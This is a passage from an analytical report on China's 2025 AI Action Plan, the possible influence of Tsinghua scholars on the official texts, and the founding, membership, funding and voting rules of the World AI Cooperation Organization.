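The White House had published its own AI Action Plan a few days before China's. Geopolitechs notes that both governments wanted more innovation, more infrastructure and an open ecosystem for developers. They differed on who should lead. The American plan calls for the United States to lead in setting global standards and, with its allies, to win a race. The Chinese plan makes the United Nations the main channel and gives priority to developing countries. CADE's *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy* (2025) describes the Chinese plan as a multilateral framework.

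That difference made the Chinese plan more attractive to countries outside the American alliance system but harder to carry out. Nobody has authority over all the states and companies the plan addresses, whereas the White House can order federal agencies to act on its own plan.

Vagueness is therefore the most obvious objection. Xiao Qian of I-AIIG partly answers it in *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026). She argues that the Action Plan moved from broad principles to practical cooperation, and that governance succeeds when countries build institutions able to implement what they declare. This is reasonable, but it implies that the plan needed an institution it did not contain, so her answer depends on WAICO.

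A second worry is that "capacity building" will mostly build markets for Chinese companies and leave poorer countries dependent on Chinese clouds and models. In the People's Daily interview that Pekingnology translated, Xue did not deny the commercial interest. He said the benefits would flow both ways, with Chinese firms finding growth abroad and the countries they serve inventing uses that the firms could bring home. Yao Xu and colleagues take dependence more seriously. They warn that a country that adopts one supplier's technology early may find it expensive to switch, and they want cooperation to provide lasting skills and institutions as well as equipment. Open models help because a country can keep running a model it has downloaded, but they do not help much if a foreign company owns the data centre.

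The plan also omits military AI, as does the Shanghai Declaration, although the specialists behind the 2018 Shanghai Initiative had raised it. Wang and Zhang, two Peking University scholars who otherwise defend China's position, wrote a few weeks after the 2025 conference that the world still had no effective mechanism to restrain autonomous weapons. China might answer that weapons belong in separate UN talks, which began in 2014 and, according to the Fudan review, have produced nothing legally binding.

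### Did Tsinghua's scholars shape these texts?

Shared wording, a documented role in the drafting, or later agreement could connect the scholars to the official texts, but only a documented role would show authorship. The table compares the scholars' main ideas with the official texts.

| Idea | Where the scholars put it forward | Official texts |
|---|---|---|
| A global framework that respects each country's practices | National expert committee, June 2019 | Initiative, October 2023, in very similar words |
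| Agile governance | National expert committee, June 2019; Xue from October 2019 | Declaration, July 2024, for industry's own norms only; absent from the Action Plan |
| An end to technology blocs | Xue, March 2024 | Initiative, October 2023, five months earlier |
| A UN scientific panel | Draft report with Alibaba, July 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025, after UN members had agreed to it |
| Accepting other countries' test results | Draft report with Alibaba, July 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
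| One contact point in each country | Draft report with Alibaba, July 2024 | Absent from the Declaration and the Action Plan |
| Rules that tighten as AI becomes more capable | Science paper, May 2024 | Absent from the Declaration and the Action Plan |
| "Security zones" for rivals to cooperate | Xue's report, 27 July 2025 | Absent from the Action Plan, published the day before |

The closest and oldest match in wording is with the expert committee's 2019 principle of open collaboration. The foreign ministry's summary of the Initiative uses nearly the same phrase, describing frameworks based on "broad consensus and with full respect for policies and practices among countries". Whoever drafted the Initiative very likely knew the committee's text. But that text was also official, so the Initiative appears to draw on an earlier official document, which is little evidence of Tsinghua's influence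 and no evidence that WAIC played a part.

Mutual acceptance of test results is the proposal most likely to have influenced policy through the conference itself. I-AIIG and Alibaba staff proposed it in Shanghai in July 2024, and the Action Plan included it a year later. On testing, the Shanghai Declaration, released the same day as their draft, had called only for sharing policies and practices. But mutual recognition is a standard tool of trade policy, so officials could easily have thought of it themselves.

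The official texts contain surprisingly little on agile governance, the idea most closely associated with Xue. The Declaration encourages "more timely and agile self-discipline norms for the industry", which covers only companies' role. The word "agile" does not appear in the Action Plan. Nor is the term distinctively Chinese, since the Global Digital Compact also calls for an agile approach.

The Action Plan also left out the scholars' more demanding proposals. On 25 July 2025, the evening before the plan came out, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and other scientists released a "Shanghai Consensus" on AI safety. Geopolitechs reports that they wanted developers to tell governments when a model reaches dangerous capabilities, and countries to agree on red lines that others can verify. The plan must have been finished by then, so the omission doesn't show that officials rejected the Consensus. But Yao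 and Xue had endorsed similar demands in Science fourteen months earlier, and the plan includes none of them. Either officials did not take that advice, or the scholars did not press it in private.

Neither Xue nor any official appears to have said publicly who wrote the Action Plan. This silence is weak evidence either way, because Chinese officials usually credit such documents to the leadership, as Ma did with the Initiative. Xue certainly had a way to give advice, since he chairs a committee under the science ministry, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, attended the High-Level Meeting on the day the plan came out. But that does not show that he used it. Similarities between the scholars' views and official texts do not show that the scholars wrote those texts either, since the line on technology blocs in the table seems to have come from the government first and been repeated by the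 scholar.

There is much more evidence that the scholars agreed with the announcements afterwards. In the 2026 interview, Xue praised President Xi's "vision and foresight" and described the government's policy without claiming any part in it. Xiao's article the same month similarly explains and endorses the Initiative and the Action Plan. Scholars elsewhere have done the same, with Wang and Zhang restating Li's three suggestions almost point by point.

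The ideas could also have come from outside Tsinghua. In October 2023, the same month China announced the Initiative, the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a report on international rules for AI and China's part in making them (Lu Chuanying and colleagues, 2023, *建构人工智能发展的国际规则*).

Xue does have a documented role in one official process, though at the United Nations. In March 2026 his institute reported that he had spoken at a consultation on the Global Dialogue, in *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (Institute for AI International Governance, 2026). That was four months before the Dialogue first met, so he was at least present while others were still deciding what it would discuss.

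## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and how will it work?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai. China proposed it at WAIC in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding treaty a year later. It is meant to help countries, mainly developing ones, get and use AI, and to bring national rules and standards closer together. WAICO probably does not legally exist yet, although Chinese officials often speak as if it did. The treaty takes effect only once three states have ratified it (formally consented to be bound by it), and China is the only one known to have done so.

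### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, in the speech that introduced the Action Plan. Xi Jinping backed the idea in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the summit of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) dates his appearance to 1 November 2025. Only six APEC members, including China, appear on WAICO's published list of signatories.

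The signing took place on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Pakistan and Laos each sent a deputy prime minister who is also foreign minister, and Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential staff, signed for Russia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

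Xi opened the conference the next morning and announced that WAICO had "come into being". According to the summary of his speech by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called for open innovation, AI that always stays under human control, exchange between civilisations, and early agreement on a global framework. To keep AI safe, he wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to American controls on chip exports.

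Xi also asked how "adaptive governance" could deal with the ethical problems that technology raises. The term is close to Xue Lan's "agile governance", which the Action Plan had left out. But it is a single phrase in a rhetorical question, and the idea is too common to trace to one scholar.

The speech included three pledges to developing countries for the next five years:

- 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars;
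- centres for applying AI, set up with six international groupings, among them the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies);
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, China's weather-warning system.

The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year, about seven or eight for each of the roughly 130 developing countries. That is modest, though far more than the 38 places at the 2025 Shanghai workshop. The MAZU figure is harder to interpret because more than 30 countries were already using the system through the cloud. Xi may have meant 30 full installations or 30 new users, but the summary is unclear.

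### The members

Eight more states signed two weeks later. Dominica's ambassador signed on 30 July and the other seven states on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows the list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. The list places Russia under Asia.

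| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
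| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said there were 38 founding members, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026), and the foreign ministry used the same figure six days later. It is unclear which state is the 38th.

Not every country that attended the conference joined the organisation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended. Thailand's prime minister praised China's contribution at the opening ceremony, but Thailand is not on SESEC's list. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are also absent from the list, although all three belong to BRICS.

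### Ratification

The standing committee of China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November 2026. Xinhua's text of the decision is one sentence long and adds no conditions. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), the committee also passed a law against cross-border corruption and a revised Water Law at the same closing meeting, and dismissed the industry minister.

At a press conference on 9 November, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China had been the first to approve the treaty and that this showed its sincerity about setting up the organisation. He said China would keep working to get WAICO running, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, Xinhua reported. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) also describes China as the first of the 38 to approve. No second ratification is known, and the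 treaty is probably not yet in force.

That could happen soon, since three is a very low threshold. Until then, "founding member" means a state that has signed. Signing shows an intention to join, but a signatory that never ratifies will owe WAICO no contributions and have no vote.

### What the treaty provides

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has written an article-by-article account of the treaty.

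Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. Members are to develop AI that serves people and is available to all, widen cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access between countries, and deal with AI's risks together. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, so it cannot fill the gap on military AI that the Shanghai Declaration and the Action Plan left.

Article 3 also lists WAICO's functions. The organisation would run a platform matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and help with capacity building. It would coordinate members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and encourage joint research and open-source software. It would also promote convergence with the UN's work on AI governance and cooperate with other international organisations. Magliveras's list of these functions includes no power to inspect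 a company, license a model or penalise a member.

Under Article 5, WAICO has only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council meets in plenary once a year and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution" (Article 6), but the treaty does not define the chairperson's powers. The Council may also set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies and, according to SESEC, admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers.

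Article 9 allows several sources of money. Each member pays an annual contribution on a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. That system has ten classes, with an extra one for the least developed countries, and a country's class determines its share of the budget. WAICO's Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras is puzzled by the choice of a postal model, but it would appeal to poor countries, which would pay very little.

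WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they must not distort the organisation's purposes. This matters because WAICO will match buyers with suppliers, and a cloud company that helped pay for the matching platform would have an interest in which suppliers the platform recommended.

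Any state may apply to join (Article 10), but the Council has to approve each application. A member may withdraw by giving at least a year's written notice (Article 17), though it still has to pay whatever it already owes.

### How the Council would vote

Under Article 7, two-thirds of all members must be present for the Council to decide anything. The Council first seeks consensus. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

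With 38 members, at least 26 must attend to meet the two-thirds requirement. If all 26 vote for or against, a proposal needs 18 votes to reach two-thirds. That is fewer than half of the 38 members, so a session with minimum attendance could adopt a decision that most members had not supported.

Abstentions lower the number further. In the UN General Assembly and many similar bodies, "voting" means casting a vote for or against, and a member that abstains does not count. If WAICO's Council follows that practice when it writes its rules of procedure, the figures are these:

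| Members | Present | Abstaining | Voting for or against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 0 | 38 | 26 |
| 38 | 26 | 0 | 26 | 18 |
| 38 | 26 | 5 | 21 | 14 |
| 29 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| 29 | 20 | 1 | 19 | 13 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower numbers, writing that any 13 of 29 members could carry a decision, and that a single vote would be enough with three members. Both figures are right only if one of the members present abstains. If everyone present votes, a decision needs 14 votes with 29 members and two with three.

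His underlying worry still holds after the correction. The treaty can enter into force with three members, and two of them could then take decisions while the third was absent. Magliveras says this would turn WAICO into a bilateral arrangement. These decisions could be important, because a new organisation has to adopt its financial regulations, scale of contributions and rules of procedure early on. States that ratify late might find these already settled. The simplest remedy would be for the first few members to postpone all but routine administrative decisions until more states had joined.

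The rule favours China less than WAICO's origins might suggest. Magliveras describes no veto or extra votes for any member, so Lesotho's vote would count as much as China's. If 26 members attended and none abstained, China would need eight allies to block a proposal and 17 to pass one. It could probably find them, at least at first.

### Arguments for and against

Supporters mostly argue that WAICO lets countries without an AI industry take part in decisions about AI. Guterres told the conference that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading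 international institution. Pakistan said it signed because of the need to narrow the AI divide, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026).

But WAICO membership gives a country little say over the companies that build the most capable models, most of which are American. Guterres's remark is also an argument for the United Nations, where every country already has a seat. The best argument for WAICO is that poorer countries would still gain a regular place to negotiate as a group with China, the likely supplier for many of them. They would have much less bargaining power if they dealt with China one at a time.

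The practical benefits are a stronger argument, although so far they come from China rather than WAICO. China pledged the 5,000 training places, the regional centres and MAZU, and could deliver them without a new organisation. Membership does not seem to be a condition either, since Djibouti and Mongolia received MAZU in 2025 and neither is on the list of signatories. WAICO would add something if the matching platform led China and other suppliers to offer what members asked for instead of what the suppliers wanted to sell.

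Critics mainly fear that WAICO will be a Chinese-led rival to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. Magliveras calls it a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. China replies that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and that its tasks include supporting the UN's work. Guterres attended the signing, which suggests that he did not see it as a hostile act.

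Magliveras expects the UN's AI bodies to produce no binding law, and thinks that rules agreed in WAICO could become a starting point for UN talks. WAICO would then influence the UN rather than compete with it, and China would have had an unusually large part in writing the rules those talks started from. This is speculative, because the functions in Article 3 are mostly to coordinate and promote, and the Council would have to go well beyond them to write binding rules.

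Standards are a more immediate way for China to gain influence. SESEC points out that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or will spread Chinese-led standards in practice. One vote per member is some protection, but not much if the members' engineers have trained in China and the systems they run are Chinese. Guo seemed to have this worry in mind on 26 October, when he said every country should gain the underlying capability to develop its own AI and that China respects countries' "digital sovereignty". He was answering a reporter's question about China's new progress report on its capacity-building plan. The report treats access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal, according to China News Service (2026). A fair test would be whether members can later afford to switch to another supplier.

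WAICO also lacks most of the leading AI powers. SESEC's list of signatories does not include the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea or India. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. On ordinary population figures, they have closer to two-fifths of the world's people, and more than two-fifths of those live in China. China has enough models and engineers to help many countries build capacity without the absent powers, but their absence matters a lot for safety. WAICO cannot set limits on the most capable systems while the United States, which develops most of them, is outside, and the present American government seems unlikely to join.

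WAICO has no evident means of enforcement, even for its own members. Defenders can fairly say that this is normal for a body meant to promote cooperation, and that far fewer states would have signed a treaty with inspections and penalties. But without enforcement, Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control would depend on each government's own laws, much as it did before WAICO.

### The Tsinghua scholars and WAICO

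Xiao Qian's argument that declarations need institutions behind them supports creating something like WAICO. WAICO would partly meet her standard because it would have a budget, a staff and a body that can make decisions, which the Action Plan lacked. But governments and companies would still have to carry out those decisions.

WAICO would do only part of what her colleagues had been asking for. Its matching platform and its work on standards overlap with the proposals in the 2024 draft report with Alibaba, but Magliveras's list of its functions includes neither joint testing nor a warning system. The "security zones" in Xue's July 2025 report, which he released the day after Li proposed WAICO, would need the United States to take part, so WAICO cannot create them with its present membership.

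No Tsinghua scholar is known to hold a post in WAICO or to have helped draft its treaty. WAICO had not yet settled its leadership when SESEC wrote its account, after the July signings. Governments will fill the Council, so scholars could most easily join through the Secretariat or a working group. WAICO will need a way to decide which members need what kind of help, and I-AIIG's capacity index might be useful for that, but there is no known plan to use it.
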